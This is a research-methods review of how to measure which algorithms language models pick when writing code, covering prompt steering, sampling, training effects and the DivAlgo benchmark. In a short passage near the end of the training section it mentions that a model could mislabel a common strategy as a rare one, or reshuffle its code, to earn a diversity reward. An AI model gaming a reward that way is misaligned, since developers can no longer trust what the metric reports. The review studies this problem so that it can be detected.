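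### Language models as reference labellers

Labelling by hand is slow, so a researcher may want to use a language model for the reference labels. Narula and colleagues used GPT-4o to check their classifier, although it was also one of the models whose programs they were studying. A model that describes any coin program with an array as "DP" may write that in its own docstrings, and may also label another model's program "DP" when its docstring contains the same description. If the classifier makes the same mistake, the measured error rate will be too low.

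Fiedler's results are weak evidence of such a problem. Gemma 4 was much worse at judging biology answers from Gemma 3, an earlier model in its family (J = 0.18), than answers from Qwen 2.5 (0.53). But Mistral Large, from another developer, showed nearly the same gap, so Gemma 3's answers may simply have been harder to judge.

Deleting comments and renaming variables before giving the code to the labelling model removes some of the misleading clues. Neumüller and colleagues replaced the names and found that language models still recognised most algorithms. The labels still need checking against the human sample, separately for each model under test.

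## Collecting solutions without influencing the choice of algorithm

Researchers can label only the programs they collect, and how they collect them can change which algorithms appear. A few extra words in the prompt can lead a model to choose a different algorithm, and discarding programs that fail their tests can remove an algorithm from the sample entirely. A careful researcher therefore uses one neutral prompt, samples many programs from each model, and keeps them all.

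### How far a prompt can steer the route

Narula and colleagues measured the effect of prompt wording in 46,535 runs. They kept the descriptions of their eleven tasks fixed and added a short cue, such as a note that the function runs on devices with very little memory. The cue doesn't change the task or the tests. A model's *route distribution* is the share of its programs for one problem that belongs to each algorithm family. *Steering* is a shift in that distribution caused by wording that leaves the task unchanged.

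The study sorts the cues into 18 groups, which it calls channels. One channel varies the role the prompt gives the model, such as professor or junior developer. Others vary the stated priority, the imported libraries, the density of comments or the year. The study covers 15 model configurations. Five are models reached through commercial services (GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7), which answered each prompt five times. The other ten are versions of open models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1 70B, which answered each prompt once at each setting.

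The table gives some of the largest shifts, pooled over all 15 configurations.

| Task | Route | Share with one cue | Share with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree traversal | Recursion | 89% (readability) | 0% (memory) |
| Fibonacci | Matrix exponentiation | 43% (professor) | 0% (junior developer) |
| Fibonacci | Memoised recursion | 83% (`functools` imported) | 17% (no import cue) |
| Evaluating expressions | Python's `eval` | 70% (prototype) | 6% (job interview) |
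| Sums over a moving window | Sliding window | 97% (speed) | 47% (correctness) |

To measure a whole channel, Narula and colleagues compare each family's share under every pair of cues and keep the largest gap:

shift = max over families a and cues c, c′ of | P(a given c) − P(a given c′) |

They calculated this for 930 combinations of model, task and channel, using only the five commercial models. The median shift was 40 percentage points and the mean was 50. The medians for individual models ranged from 0 for GPT-4o to 100 for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o kept to one route in about half of its combinations.

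Even supposedly irrelevant cues, such as team names, project codenames, colours and random identifiers, produced shifts of more than 15 points in 48.2% of 110 combinations. Cues that could plausibly affect the choice of algorithm, such as the stated priority, did so in 77.7% of 220 combinations.

The 48.2% probably overstates how much a team name matters. With five runs per cue, a single unusual program moves a share by 20 points, which exceeds the threshold. The measure also picks the largest gap among nine or ten cues. If a model filled a table 80% of the time whatever the prompt said, the highest and lowest observed shares across ten cues with five runs each would still differ by about 49 points on average. Runs in this study also varied, though usually less than that. A researcher can find out how much of a shift is chance by running one prompt 50 times, splitting the results into ten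 groups of five, and calculating the same gap.

The biggest effects were too consistent to be due to chance. Narula and colleagues repeated six prompts 20 times each with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Claude used matrix exponentiation in all 20 Fibonacci programs when the prompt described a professor, but kept two running values in all 20 when the prompt described a junior developer or no one. Both models used Morris traversal in all 20 tree programs when memory was the priority, and recursion in all 20 when readability was the priority.

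### Writing a neutral prompt and keeping it fixed

A neutral prompt contains the problem statement with its promises and limits, the function signature, an example or two, and the output format. It leaves out roles, praise for particular qualities of code, and import lines. Import lines are easy to overlook because they look like boilerplate, but mentioning `functools`, the library that contains `lru_cache`, made memoised recursion the usual Fibonacci solution.

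Published "default" prompts often contain wording that could influence the choice of algorithm. For ordinary sampling, Jangra and Muresan tell the model it is an expert competitive programmer and ask for an efficient solution. In Narula and colleagues' Fibonacci experiment, assigning a competitive-programmer role raised the share of solutions using matrix exponentiation from 0% to 31%. Such a prompt can still support a comparison between models if they all receive it, but the resulting shares describe what models do when told to act like contest programmers.

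A prompt's wording matters as well as its content. Narula and colleagues tried four ways of saying that speed was important in the Fibonacci task and concluded that phrasing has almost no effect once the meaning is the same, but their numbers fit that conclusion poorly. Matrix exponentiation appeared in 14% of the programs when the prompt used "time critical" in capitals and in 41% when it put the same idea in ordinary language. With about 35 programs for each phrasing, a gap that large would be unusual by chance.

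No wording is neutral, so it helps to write three or four plain versions of the prompt and run every model on all of them. If a model fills tables in 80% of its programs under one version and 40% under another, a single average would hide the effect of the wording. Each program should also come from a fresh conversation, because a model with its previous answer in context may repeat or avoid it. Coding assistants add their own instructions and project files, so it is better to access the model directly.

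### Repeated draws, even at temperature 0

A single run may not be enough to identify a model's choice, even at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next piece of text, and at 0 the model should always pick the likeliest one. But in Narula and colleagues' repeated runs at this setting, 21.1% of the groups contained more than one label, usually because the model had changed its approach.

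Some models vary their output more than others. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, Jacopin (2026) had several models write the same priority queue at temperature 0. Mistral Medium produced 50 different texts in 50 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4 produced the same text every time. Claude Opus 4.6 also varied, but in one set of ten runs its versions differed only in details such as variable names and comments, and all passed the tests. Counting distinct texts would therefore overstate the number of algorithms.

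*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) attributes variation at temperature 0 to hardware, such as parallel calculation on graphics processors. It also notes that GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature. The GPT-5 runs that Narula and colleagues list under temperature 0 therefore probably used the service's own setting. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code, model vendors have been moving away from user-controlled sampling. For current models, the practical choice is often to use the default settings and record them.

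The number of runs needed depends on what the researcher wants to detect. Narula and colleagues calculate that 35 runs per prompt would detect a 15-point shift only 25% to 39% of the time. By the same formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% takes about 170 runs per prompt, while a rise from 50% to 90% takes about 19. Rarely used algorithms also take many runs to find. If a model uses an algorithm 5% of the time, five runs have a 77% chance of missing it, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

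When a model writes only one program per cue, random variation in its choice of algorithm can look like an effect of the cue. Every share is then either 0% or 100%, so every shift is either 0 or 100 points. When Narula and colleagues raised the temperature of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B from 0 to 1, its average shift rose from 50 to 65 points. The cues may have had a stronger effect at the higher temperature, but more random choices alone would also have raised the average.

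The dates of the runs also matter, because a company can change a model without changing its name. In the main experiment, GPT-4o's Fibonacci programs for the professor prompt included two that used matrix exponentiation, two that used tables and one that used naive recursion. When Narula and colleagues repeated the prompt 20 times in a separate check, all 20 programs used two running values. They suspect the model had changed in between. Running all the models and prompts in random order over the same few days prevents such a change from looking like an effect of the prompt.

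### Keeping the programs that fail

Many studies keep only programs that pass the tests. That is sensible if the question is which working solutions a user would receive, but it gives a distorted picture of what the model tries to do. If p(r) is the share of all programs that use route r, and c(r) is the fraction of those that pass, then

share of r among correct programs = p(r) × c(r) / sum of p(s) × c(s) over all routes s

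Suppose a model writes 100 Fibonacci programs. Sixty keep two running values, and all of them are correct. The other 40 use matrix exponentiation, and 10 of them are correct. Matrix exponentiation accounts for 40% of the attempts but only 14% of the correct programs (10 of 70), so someone who saw only the correct programs would underestimate how often the model chooses it.

When the prompt described a professor who prefers algorithms with proven bounds, GPT-5 tried matrix exponentiation in four of five runs, and all five programs failed. A sample limited to correct programs would therefore contain nothing from GPT-5 under this prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 used the same method and passed every time, while Gemini 3 Flash avoided the difficulty by writing naive recursion.

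Small mistakes caused most failures of this kind. Of 17 matrix programs that failed the Fibonacci tests, 15 gave wrong answers for the first numbers in the sequence (n ≤ 2).

The opposite mistake is to treat every attempt as a valid solution. In the rate-limiting task, a program decides which requests to allow based on how many arrived recently. When the prompt stressed memory, 71% of the labelled programs counted requests in time intervals instead of storing each arrival time, compared with 5% without a cue. But only 4 of the 35 programs passed the tests, possibly because grouping requests into intervals can lose their exact times. The cue clearly changed what the models attempted, but the 71% is weak evidence of how they choose among working solutions. The tree-traversal shift doesn't have this problem, because every program in that comparison passed.

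It is therefore best to report the route distribution for all programs, the pass rate of each route, and the route distribution for correct programs. Failed programs need to be labeled by their structure, since their intermediate values may be wrong. Replies with no usable program should have their own category.

### Asking for each route by name

A model may avoid an algorithm because it can't implement it correctly or because it prefers another. To separate preference from ability, the researcher adds a control condition in which the prompt names the algorithm to use but is otherwise unchanged. The researcher repeats this for every algorithm family on the list, recording how often the program uses the requested algorithm and how often it passes the tests.

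As a control, Narula and colleagues asked GPT-5 for matrix exponentiation by name, and it used the method and passed in all five runs. Its failures under the professor prompt therefore don't reflect an inability to write the algorithm. Five runs per prompt is a small sample, but if both prompts had the same pass rate, a split this clean would occur less than 1% of the time.

The full control is the earlier set of 120 runs, which covered three tasks and three commercial models. Every program passed its tests, and 118 complied under normalised labels. In the two exceptions, GPT-5 used an explicit stack instead of Morris traversal.

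A model that complies with direct requests can still be easy to steer. In the main experiment, the three models in this control had a median shift of 40 points across 556 combinations of task and channel. When nobody names an algorithm, the model has to infer what kind of solution would suit the situation, and the cues affect that inference.

Results on contest problems are much less encouraging. Jangra and Muresan gave three open models (Gemma 4 in two sizes and Phi-4) labels describing the approach of a human solution. The overlap between the requested paradigm and the model's programs was 93.8% when the labels matched the model's usual paradigm, but only 34.7% when they described the other human approach, up from 15.4% without a request.

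These problems are harder than tree traversal and the models are smaller, so inability may explain much of the gap. The request was also less specific, since "Morris traversal" names a complete method, while a label such as "greedy" leaves the model to work out the rule for each choice. If a model fails with the label alone, the researcher can add a short description of the steps. If it then succeeds, it can implement the algorithm but may not be able to find it, and if it still fails, it probably can't implement the algorithm reliably.

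Programs from this control should never enter the neutral sample, because they show only what a model can write. The neutral sample is for measuring which algorithm the model chooses when the prompt leaves the choice open.

### How training changes variety

Developers often train coding models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several programs for a problem, automated tests check them, and training makes programs like the successful ones more likely. This could narrow the model's choice of algorithm even if the reward treats all correct programs equally, because an algorithm that appears more often in the samples is rewarded more often and so becomes more common still.

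Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, tested how different rewards affect repetition. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on three collections of programming problems and drew 200 programs per test problem from each trained model. They measured repetition with JPlag, a tool for detecting plagiarism in code. JPlag turns each program into a sequence of code elements, ignoring variable names and comments, and looks for matching stretches. Its similarity score runs from 0 to 1. For n programs, JPlag diversity is

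1 − (sum of similarities over all pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The simplest reward counts correct programs. A pass@k-aware reward instead depends on whether at least one of k programs succeeds. In its basic form, a program gets credit only if the whole group would have failed without it, so if two programs pass, neither gets credit. This removes the incentive to repeat a solution that already works. A variant called PKPO averages the credit over all subgroups of size k.

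Le Bronnec and colleagues also tried training models with a reward for variety. They kept the reward for correctness and added a bonus for each program that lowers the average JPlag similarity of its group. The table compares each trained model with the same model before this training, over 2,745 combinations of model and problem. The pass@k columns give the average change in percentage points.

| Reward | Diversity rose | Diversity fell | Mean change in diversity | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
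|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 36.1% | 57.2% | −0.046 | +9.5 | +10.6 |
| Pass@k-aware | 66.9% | 32.4% | +0.123 | +4.5 | +12.4 |
| PKPO | 60.0% | 38.9% | +0.083 | +7.2 | +15.5 |
| Correctness plus variety | 77.4% | 22.6% | +0.298 | +16.4 | +17.3 |

Training for correctness alone usually increased repetition, though the average change was small. Adding a bonus for variety had a much larger effect and also improved accuracy. When the researchers kept this bonus but removed the correctness reward, accuracy collapsed.

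Failed programs also need separate treatment. Le Bronnec and colleagues grouped programs with a JPlag similarity above 0.7 and calculated an effective number of groups, which is lower when a few groups contain most of the programs. With the pass@k-aware reward, Qwen3-4B produced about 48 effective groups on one set of contest problems, but only 3.3 among its correct programs. Nearly all of the apparent variety came from programs that didn't work.

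JPlag detects repeated implementations rather than repeated algorithms. In one of the paper's examples, two programs find the largest number in a mixed list. One tracks the maximum in a loop, and the other builds a list of the numbers and takes its maximum. Most researchers would say both use the same algorithm, but their similarity is only 0.68, just low enough for them to be separated. After training with the bonus for variety, Qwen3-8B's correct solutions to short introductory problems formed 81 effective groups, though such problems don't have 81 algorithms each. Training a model to lower a similarity score also makes that score weaker evidence of variety in algorithms, since the model can learn to rearrange its code without changing the method.

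### Evidence about strategies and newer models

Later studies come closer to counting routes. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-14B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, with 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. The largest drops were on coding questions, although the training contained no coding problems. On one coding question, the original model used three strategies, while the trained model used the same one in all 16 answers.

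After training, 12.7% of the model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may not be new, since a strategy that the original model uses in 5% of its answers has a 44% chance of not appearing in a sample of 16. Cheng and colleagues had a language model extract the strategies from the written reasoning, so the counts may not match the algorithms in the final programs.

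*DyJR* (2026) reports a much sharper narrowing in mathematics. When Qwen3-4B attempted each of 50 problems 16 times, it used at least two strategies on 78% of the problems before training and 12% after GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The figure was 58% after training with a method that also keeps recent successful answers likely. These counts include strategies that led to wrong answers.

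In *EliteReplay*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) identified the strategies used in SQL database queries from the queries' syntax trees. With four existing training methods, Qwen3.5-4B kept only 30% to 39% of the correct strategies it had used before training. With their own method, which repeatedly trains the model on stored, varied correct solutions, it kept about 60%. On one benchmark, their method solved nearly the same share of questions within 128 attempts as the best existing method (74.8% against 73.7%), but with 9.1 correct strategies per question instead of 6.2. Some of these strategies may be closer to implementations than to algorithms, since a database can execute two differently written queries in the same way.

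Learning correct solutions doesn't have to narrow the range this much. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) used number puzzles that each have several solutions. A small model trained on one worked solution per puzzle covered 47% of the possible solutions to new puzzles. The same starting model, trained with reinforcement learning instead, covered 27% late in training.

Developers can also reward rare strategies directly, but the model's own label for its strategy is a poor basis for the reward. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) warns that a model could attach a rare strategy's name to a program that uses a common one, so its training method checks the code before giving the reward.

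All of these comparisons before and after training use small models, with at most 14 billion parameters. Narula and colleagues used larger commercial models, but newer versions have replaced them. Jangra and Muresan sampled more recent models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, but did not test how incidental cues affect them. We therefore don't yet know whether today's strongest models are as easy to steer, so a study of them should include its own tests of prompt wording and a requested-route control.

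## Comparing route choice between models and with people

Suppose two models each write 20 correct programs for the same problem from the same neutral prompt. Model A uses dynamic programming 18 times and a greedy method twice, while model B uses dynamic programming 16 times and a greedy method 4 times. From these counts we can calculate how varied each model's choices are and how often the two models choose the same route.

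### Measuring one model's variety

The *effective number of routes* is a count of routes weighted by how evenly the model uses them. If p(r) is the share of programs that use route r,

effective number = exp( −Σ p(r) ln p(r) )

For A, the expression in brackets is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325, which gives 1.38 effective routes. B has 1.65. A model that always used one route would score 1, and one that used two equally often would score 2.

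A score near 2 can also come from a very uneven distribution. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), fifteen models wrote metaphors about time. Among the 617 answers that settled on a single metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86, although 85.1% compared time to a river. The share of the most common route is therefore worth reporting as well.

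Another measure is the number of different routes we would expect to see in K programs. Lee, Chon and colleagues (2025), in *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?*, call it DA@K, where DA stands for "distinct algorithms". If a model wrote N programs, and s(r) of them use route r,

DA@K = Σ [ 1 − C(N − s(r), K) / C(N, K) ]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the probability that a draw of K programs misses route r. A draw of five programs from A must include dynamic programming, because only two of the 20 use anything else. The draw misses the greedy method with probability C(18, 5)/C(20, 5) = 8,568/15,504, or 0.55. The expected number of routes is therefore 1 + 0.45 = 1.45.

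| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common route | 90% | 80% |
| Effective number of routes | 1.38 | 1.65 |
| Expected routes in five programs | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| Chance that two of its programs share a route | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Model B looks more varied on every measure, but 20 programs from each model are too few to be sure. If both models had the same underlying preferences, a gap at least this large would still appear about two times in three.

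### Agreement needs a baseline

If we draw one program from each model, the probability that they share a route is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Two programs from the same model also match 74% of the time, averaged over A and B, so the counts provide no evidence that the two models differ.

*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) makes a similar comparison using written answers to questions with no single correct answer. One answer from each of 16 models amounted to 1.69 effective "voices", which suggests that the models are nearly interchangeable. Sixteen answers from a single model amounted to 1.43, so using different models added at least 0.26, and probably somewhat more, because the single model's answers also varied with the order of a list in the prompt.

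Agreement must be calculated separately for each problem and then averaged. Suppose model A always fills a table for the coin problem and chooses greedily for the meeting problem, while model B does the opposite. Each model uses each method half the time, so their overall distributions are identical, but they never agree on either problem.

Some problems also have one dominant route. In Narula and colleagues' shortest-path task, 94% of the unconstrained programs used Dijkstra's algorithm, so two unconstrained programs drawn at random match 89% of the time. Agreement of 89% between two models would therefore be unremarkable on this problem but striking on one with two equally popular routes.

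A common way to allow for this is to calculate

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) notes that Cohen's kappa and several related measures share this form but define observed and expected agreement differently. For routes, a useful expected value is how often two people's programs for the same problem take the same route. If people split evenly between dynamic programming and greedy, that value is 0.50, and the models' agreement of 0.74 gives a score of 0.48. If people split 85 to 15, the expected value rises to 0.745, and the models' score is about zero.

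A researcher can also look for problems that models solve by several different routes. *FrontierSmith* (2026), a system for generating open-ended programming problems, ranks candidate problems using an estimate of the probability that two model-written solutions to the same problem use different strategies.

A weak baseline can make ordinary similarity look like convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined a study that had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. The unrelated answers had a median similarity of only 0.11, so the study's threshold of 0.8 for convergence looked demanding. But when two answers to the same prompt expressed different ideas, their median similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained. When comparing programs,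 other programs that solve the same problem by different routes are a fairer baseline than programs that solve different problems.

### Counting algorithms in human and model solutions

Lee and colleagues compared model-written and human-written solutions to contest problems from APPS, a collection that includes problems from AtCoder and Codeforces. They had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, explain two correct programs and decide whether they used similar logic. They did not have a list of algorithm families.

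A procedure then used these decisions to group the programs. It picked a program at random, put every remaining program that the judge had labeled similar to it in the same group, and repeated this with whatever was left. The groups can depend on which program is picked first. Suppose the judge labels X similar to Y, and Y similar to Z, but not X similar to Z. Starting from Y puts all three in one group, while starting from X leaves Z in a separate group.

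Lee and colleagues then calculated DA@K and the effective number of algorithms (EA), which is the effective number of routes when each group counts as one route. The table shows EA for people, for the most varied of the six models in the main comparison, and for GPT-4o.

| Problems | People | Most varied model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder, introductory | 2.08 | 1.65 | 1.22 |
| AtCoder, interview | 2.82 | 1.61 | 1.33 |
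| AtCoder, competition | 2.48 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| Codeforces, introductory | 2.31 | 1.72 | 1.38 |
| Codeforces, interview | 2.20 | 1.65 | 1.35 |
| Codeforces, competition | 2.21 | 1.58 | 1.42 |

People used more algorithms than models in every row, though not many more. In 25 solutions to an introductory AtCoder problem, the expected number of algorithms was about three for people and two for models. GPT-4o had one of the highest success rates but was usually among the least varied models.

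Sample sizes explain part of the gap on AtCoder. The introductory problems had about 98 human solutions each, while GPT-4o wrote only 20 programs per problem, and small samples tend to miss rare algorithms. Sample size can't be the whole explanation, though, because introductory Codeforces problems had only about 18 human solutions each, and people's EA was still 2.31 against GPT-4o's 1.38.

Pooling solutions from several models raised EA on some problems. On introductory Codeforces problems, a pool from Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-4o had an EA of 1.92, compared with 1.72 for the best single model. On introductory AtCoder problems, the same pool's EA was barely higher than the best single model's (1.56 against 1.55).

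#### Can a language model judge similarity?

The judge made some clear mistakes. In one problem, the task is to count the three-digit passwords that are possible when each digit can be anything from 1 to N. One program computes N³, and another generates every password and counts them. A study of routes has to distinguish these two approaches, but the judge called them similar because both "count the number of possible combinations".

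Eight students reviewed the judge's reasoning on 60 pairs of programs. They accepted 91% of its decisions when the programs' text was nearly the same, but only 72% when the text differed most. The students also disagreed with each other more as the programs grew less alike, with Cohen's kappa falling from 0.58 to 0.25. Lee and colleagues note, for example, that some people see breadth-first and depth-first search as the same logic and others don't. The students had no written list of algorithm families, which would settle such cases.

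Stronger judges and a clear definition seem to help, at least in mathematics. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people compared 80 pairs of correct solutions using a written definition of "different approaches". Two annotators agreed on 80% of the pairs, and GPT-5.2 matched the final human labels on 85%. On the 64 pairs where the annotators agreed, GPT-5.2 differed from them only twice.

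The same study found that measures that take less compute, based on wording or embeddings, could usually tell a set of solutions with one approach from a set with two. They did much worse at telling two approaches from three, or three from four. One reason is that correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text whatever their approach. The same is probably true of programs, since they all read the same input and print the same kind of answer.

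### How DivAlgo compares programs

Jangra and Muresan built *DivAlgo* to make this comparison on a much larger scale. They started from CodeContests+, a collection of 11,690 contest problems with 4.36 million correct submissions. They kept only the C++ programs to avoid comparing programs in different languages. They also removed duplicate problems, problems without a statement, and problems with fewer than 20 correct C++ programs. This left 9,193 problems with an average of 176 correct programs each.

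Having a language model compare every pair of programs would have cost too much, so they first used two cheaper measures. One compares program dependence graphs, which record how each statement's values and decisions affect other statements. The other compares embeddings from CodeXEmbed, a model trained to search for code. For each problem, they used both measures to pick programs that were far apart, added five random ones, and formed three pairs with low similarity. Two small commercial models judged whether the programs in each pair used different algorithms, and a third decided when they disagreed.

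The benchmark has 7,623 problems, 1,000 of them reserved for testing. Each problem comes with two human solutions that were chosen to be different and are labeled at the three levels described earlier. It also has a larger pool of human solutions, typically about 25.

#### The accuracy of the similarity measure

Jangra and Muresan measured how well their six AI judges agreed on the 100 pairs mentioned earlier by comparing each judge with the majority view of the other five. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen different pair as more different than a randomly chosen similar pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1. The judges scored about 0.85, CodeXEmbed 0.709 and the dependence graphs 0.657.

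They then trained CodeXEmbed on 14,195 pairs that language models had labelled, producing CodeX-SFT, a measure that needs little compute. In this step, called distillation, a small model is trained to reproduce the judgements of larger ones. On 700 separate pairs, training raised the AUC from 0.686 to 0.727, so the measure still ranks a different pair and a similar pair in the wrong order about 27% of the time.

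The reference labels in this test came from six language models rather than people. Jangra and Muresan cite the low human agreement in Lee and colleagues' study as a reason for relying on models, since their own contest programs differ even more in length and wording. That reason is practical, but it doesn't show how often people would agree with the labels.

CodeX-SFT also does only moderately well on Zhang and Lu's hand-made pairs. Its average similarity score is 0.87 for pairs of programs that take the same steps in different code, and 0.65 for pairs that reach the same result by different steps. The untrained version scores 0.97 and 0.89, so training widened the gap from 0.08 to 0.22. But pairs with similar code and different steps still score 0.93, so the measure still gives high scores to code that looks similar.

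### The Vendi score

*DivAlgo* measures the variety of a whole collection with the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, derived from the way ecologists count species. For n programs, make an n×n grid K in which each entry is the similarity of two programs, with 1 for identical. Divide every entry by n and find the eigenvalues λ of the result. These are n numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the similarities divide the collection into independent parts. The score is

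Vendi = exp( −Σ λ ln λ )

If similarity is 1 for programs on the same route and 0 otherwise, the score equals the effective number of routes. Model A's grid then has one 18×18 block of ones and one 2×2 block of ones. Its nonzero eigenvalues, divided by the 20 programs, are the route shares 0.9 and 0.1, so the score is again 1.38.

When similarities lie between 0 and 1, the score is no longer a count of routes. Suppose 25 programs all use the same algorithm, and every pair has a similarity of 0.87, the average for same-step pairs in the test above. The largest eigenvalue is 0.875 and the other 24 are 0.0052 each, which gives a score of 2.2 instead of 1. If all 25 programs use different algorithms and every pair has a similarity of 0.65, the score is 5.5 instead of 25. A *DivAlgo* score of 14 therefore does not mean that people used 14 algorithms, and a model with a third of that score did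 not necessarily use a third as many.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the formula to a family of scores that give more or less weight to rare items. With all-or-nothing similarity, the score of order 2 is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. This is 1.22 for model A, because its rare greedy programs count for less. As the order approaches 0, the score approaches 2, the number of routes.

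Sample size also affects the score. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) finds that samples below 10,000 are adequate when the similarities come from embeddings of limited length, but *DivAlgo* has only dozens of programs per problem. In one *DivAlgo* experiment, the score rose from 8.83 to 10.97 when the average sample grew from about 25 programs to 40, so scores are comparable only when the samples are the same size.

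### What the 24 models wrote

Jangra and Muresan had each of 24 models write 50 programs per test problem from an ordinary prompt and kept the correct ones. The human solutions scored 14.27. The most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84, even though it had more correct programs per problem (about 43, compared with 27 for humans). With equal-sized samples, people scored 13.29 and the model scored 4.18, which is 31% of the human score.

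The percentages do not rank the models fairly. Qwen2.5 0.5B, the weakest model, reached 85% of the human score (3.04 against 3.59), but only on the 49 problems it solved at least twice, with about eight programs per problem from each side. With so few programs, people have little room to show more variety than the model.

#### Asking for variety

Changing the prompt narrowed the gap much more than raising the temperature did. In "verbalized" sampling, the model wrote five solutions in one reply. In iterative prompting, each new prompt included the model's earlier solutions and required a fundamentally different approach. The table compares the results of these methods for Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, with human samples of the same size.

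| Method | Gemma 4 31B | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, temperature 0.8 | 4.14 | 13.15 |
| Ordinary prompt, temperature 1.2 | 4.58 | 13.16 |
| Five solutions in one reply | 7.45 | 13.01 |
| Iterative prompting | 8.83 | 13.31 |

On the 412 problems with at least 25 correct solutions from both the model and people, iterative prompting reached 70.5% of the human score. The model can therefore write many programs that it rarely produces by default.

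#### Pooling the models

At matched sample sizes, a pool of programs from all 24 models scored 6.69, compared with 4.32 for the most varied single model. (The 4.84 above comes from larger samples.) The pool was still less varied than Gemma 4 31B alone with iterative prompting. Pooling three models prompted for variety gave 9.53, only 0.70 more than Gemma alone, and required about three times as much generation.

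Jangra and Muresan conclude that different models share preferences that pooling cannot overcome, but their pool of 24 models is less varied than its size suggests. Only five models got more than half of their programs right, and 13 got fewer than a tenth right. Based on the pass rates, Google's six Gemini and Gemma 4 models wrote about 71% of all the correct programs. If each correct program counts equally in the pool, the comparison is mostly between one company's models. Many of the other models, such as CodeLlama and StarCoder2, are small and date from 2023 or 2024, and the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI are absent.

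#### Following the popular approach

The models also tended to choose the approach that was more popular among people. For each problem, Jangra and Muresan counted how many human and model programs were close to each of the two selected human solutions. An approach's popularity among people and its popularity among models had a correlation of 0.695, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The correlation fits the idea that models learn their preferences from human code, but people and models could also both prefer a method because it is simpler or faster. Part of the correlation may also come from the measurement. If CodeX-SFT rates one of the two solutions as close to almost any program, perhaps because it is short and plain, that solution will look popular with both people and models. Labelling a sample by hand would show how much of the correlation is due to this effect.

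#### Reproducing two human solutions

The last experiment tested whether ten programs from a model included both approaches in the selected human pair. A program matched a human solution if the two shared at least one label at the level where the pair differed. The table gives the share of problems on which Gemma 4 31B covered both approaches, with the human pool for comparison.

| The two solutions differ in | Ordinary prompt | Iterative prompting | Labels given in the prompt | People |
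|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | 28.2% | 60.8% | 46.6% | 70.0% |
| Technique | 21.8% | 37.9% | 40.9% | 59.0% |
| Data structure only | 10.0% | 23.3% | 15.5% | 79.6% |

Iterative prompting beat explicit labels in two of the three rows, so the model could often find the second approach without a description of it. Steering with labels also had limited success in the results described earlier, where asking for the approach a model didn't normally use raised the overlap in paradigm from 15.4% to 34.7%. The gains were similar at all three levels of labelling, from 16.6 to 19.8 percentage points.

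The gap between Gemma and people was largest for data structures. This may have little to do with problem-solving, since programmers have habits about how they store values, and those habits differ from person to person.

### What a pool of human solutions represents

Each *DivAlgo* pool contains work by many people, while a model's sample is more like one person solving the same problem 50 times. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) criticises an earlier study for similarly comparing one model's consistency over two runs with the agreement between two people. Nobody has 50 independent solutions to one problem from the same contestant, so *DivAlgo* can't show whether a model is less varied than an individual programmer.

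Comparing one model's 50 programs with the human pool is still useful for some questions. If thousands of programmers let one model choose their algorithms, its 50 programs reasonably approximate what they would submit, and the human pool shows what they might have written without it. The pool of 24 models is a closer match for comparing models with people as problem-solvers, though its members are far less independent than 24 strangers.

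The choice of problems also favours people. *DivAlgo* includes a problem only if its human solutions contain a pair that the judges considered different, but doesn't require this of model solutions. Problems on which people all use one method are therefore likely to be missing. Jangra and Muresan also don't explain how they selected the roughly 25 solutions in each pool from an average of 176. A random selection would be fair, but one that favoured dissimilar programs would raise the human score.

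Personal coding style could raise it further. Contest programmers often start from their own templates, abbreviations and helper functions, and CodeX-SFT is sensitive to how code looks. Rewriting all the programs in one style and scoring them again would measure this effect. Lee and colleagues found a smaller gap, roughly two algorithms against one and a half, which may be closer to the difference in routes, although their judge was also weak.

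Recent collections of human solutions may also include code written with AI. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), which compares the creativity of people and models, checked for AI use by comparing its 102 human participants with people from earlier studies. A study of route choice could similarly compare contest solutions submitted before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

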